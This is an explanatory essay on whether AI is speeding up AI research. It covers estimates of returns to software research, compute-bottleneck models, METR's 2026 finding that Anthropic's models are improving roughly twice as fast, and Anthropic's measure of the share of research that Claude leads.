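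The record of research effort does distinguish the accelerating case from the slowing one. Dividing the growth of technology by the growth of effort gives *λ*/*β*, which researchers call *r*. This is the number of times the technology doubles when research effort doubles, and it is 1.2 in the accelerating case and 0.8 in the slowing one. For chips, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an *r* of about 5. An *r* of 1.2 is enough for hyperbolic growth, but the acceleration is gentle at first, and each doubling takes only about 7 percent less time than the one before.

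### Returns to software research

AI could speed up software research much sooner than the building of chip factories, so the argument is mostly about *r* for software. The introduction to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study of expert forecasts, mentions economic models in which many years of progress take only months, and notes that significant disagreement remains.

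Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated *r* for several kinds of software in 2024. Their best data came from the chess program Stockfish, for which *r* was about 0.8, slightly too low for the feedback to accelerate. Central estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, but much less certain. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a midpoint of 1.2. They thought fully automating AI software research had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same time.

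The estimates range from well below 1 to well above it, which leaves the main question open. They are also affected by the problems of measuring algorithmic progress. If much of the measured improvement came from running the same algorithms on larger computers, as Gundlach and colleagues found for small language models, then the figures overestimate what researchers contributed. The true *r* would be lower, and an AI workforce with no new chips would improve software more slowly than past progress would lead us to expect.

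### Would scarce computing power block the feedback?

AI researchers test their ideas in experiments that need expensive chips. If AI multiplied the thinking but the number of chips stayed the same, researchers might have far more ideas than they could test. How much this would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus used to ask how easily computers replace other inputs. Kwa (2026) applies the standard formula to coding and other research work. If thinking, *T*, and computing, *C*, are equally important, the same formula gives

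$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}T^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity. The table shows what happens to research effort when thinking increases but computing doesn't.

| Elasticity | Effort with ten times the thinking | Effort with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 16 times |
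| 1 | 3.2 times | Unlimited |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | Unlimited |

Scarce computing would stop the feedback almost at once at 0.5, while at 0.8 research could change enormously before reaching a limit. The two cases differ much less at first than they do eventually, so observing the first stage of a speed-up gives little evidence of where it will end.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which would mean that thinking can easily replace computing. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra chips. The data don't show which model is right.

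People who expect the bottleneck to be mild argue that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and that researchers can test ideas on small models first. But small tests can mislead. A company that tested the transformer only on small models would have underrated it, because its advantage grew with scale.

Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to

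$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{computing}^{0.45}$$

This has an elasticity of 1, so the pace of research has no ceiling, but it doubles only when AI makes researchers about 3.5 times as productive. It also raises the threshold for the feedback when computing is fixed. An *r* estimated from years in which staff and computing grew together must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for AI labour alone to produce hyperbolic growth. Davidson and Houlden define *r* by doublings of cognitive work, so the threshold for their figure stays at 1.

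In practice, computing grows, and Kwa estimates that it triples each year. By this formula, that raises research effort 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI. Some of that increase only makes up for ideas getting harder to find, so it doesn't translate directly into faster progress.

### Signs of a speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about AI's role in its own research than its competitors have. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that each contributor added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, their productivity rose by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast.

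Eight times as much code is not necessarily eight times as useful. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for similar tasks when they could use AI. Researchers may also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa estimates that productivity rose about 2.5-fold, which implies that research is about 1.7 times as fast. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

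Capability scores are a more direct measure. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

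The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR suggests Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks, and it is uncertain how far it applies to less tidy work.

The acceleration is evidence of feedback only if it comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This attribution is the least certain part of the assessment and the most important for the singularity hypothesis. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this attribution. METR also thinks that other causes probably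 contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a public document in August, Anthropic described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, however, the company called it plausible that the true factor was above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

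Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that doubling the pace of overall progress requires far more than doubling research labour. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs, so if these grow no faster than before, software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Improving software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, an increase Cotra puts at 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about tenfold.

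Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's estimate. But people are poor judges of this. In METR's earlier trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. This was partly because they were inexperienced with the tools, which would hardly apply to Anthropic's researchers.

### How much of the research AI leads

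Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026). According to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026), the company reached this figure by sampling about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

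By August, Claude was leading about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that it did most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Claude models rated Claude's own contribution, so an independent check would be valuable.

Even if the 26 percent of tasks took no time at all, research would be only 1.35 times as fast if everything else took as long as before, by the same arithmetic as Thorstad's bottleneck. Most of a doubling in pace would have to come from the work that people and AI do together. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. But the last tasks may well be the hardest to automate,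 and by the bottleneck arithmetic they matter most.

### One doubling or the start of several

Feedback would produce a single doubling of pace early on, but so could a one-time improvement. If people still do the research in the accelerating case from the table, and a new tool doubles their effort once, technology's growth rate jumps from 60 to 91 percent a year. The faster progress uses up ideas sooner, though, and half of the extra growth disappears within about 20 months. In the long run, growth returns to its old rate, with the technology about 17 months ahead of where it would have been.

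AI's contribution would have to keep growing even to hold progress steady at twice the old rate. Human staff numbers are rising about as fast as before, as Cotra points out, so AI has to supply an ever larger multiple of their work as further progress gets harder. For progress to keep accelerating, AI's contribution has to grow faster still. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The forecast depends mostly on that assumption, and one change in the growth rate doesn't show how the rate will change next.

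In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may just have started training its models with large amounts of reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the industry's best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but they aren't.

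This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all companies together, and its view that other causes contributed in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgment that AI is now the main cause, but most of the evidence for that isn't public. Mowshowitz thinks the released models alone could show a single jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models point to a sustained faster rate. Including the newest internal results raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The size of the change also surprised some forecasters, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

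Epoch AI warns that the growing number of models can look like faster progress, because more frequent releases make each improvement appear in the data sooner. To correct for this in one of its tests for acceleration, it draws a line between the scores of successive record-setting models instead of keeping the best score flat until the next release.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. New scores should show whether it happens, but not immediately. The trend METR fitted to Anthropic's recent models rises by about 29 points a year. In three months, the index will gain 7.3 points if that rate holds, or 7.9 if the rate is on course to double again within a year. This 0.6-point difference is smaller than the gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points that dprkay noticed between unreleased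 and public models with the same date, which may be versions of the same system. After a year, the two forecasts differ by 13 points, which should be enough to distinguish them if the benchmarks can still measure the difference, but many benchmarks are already close to their maximum scores.
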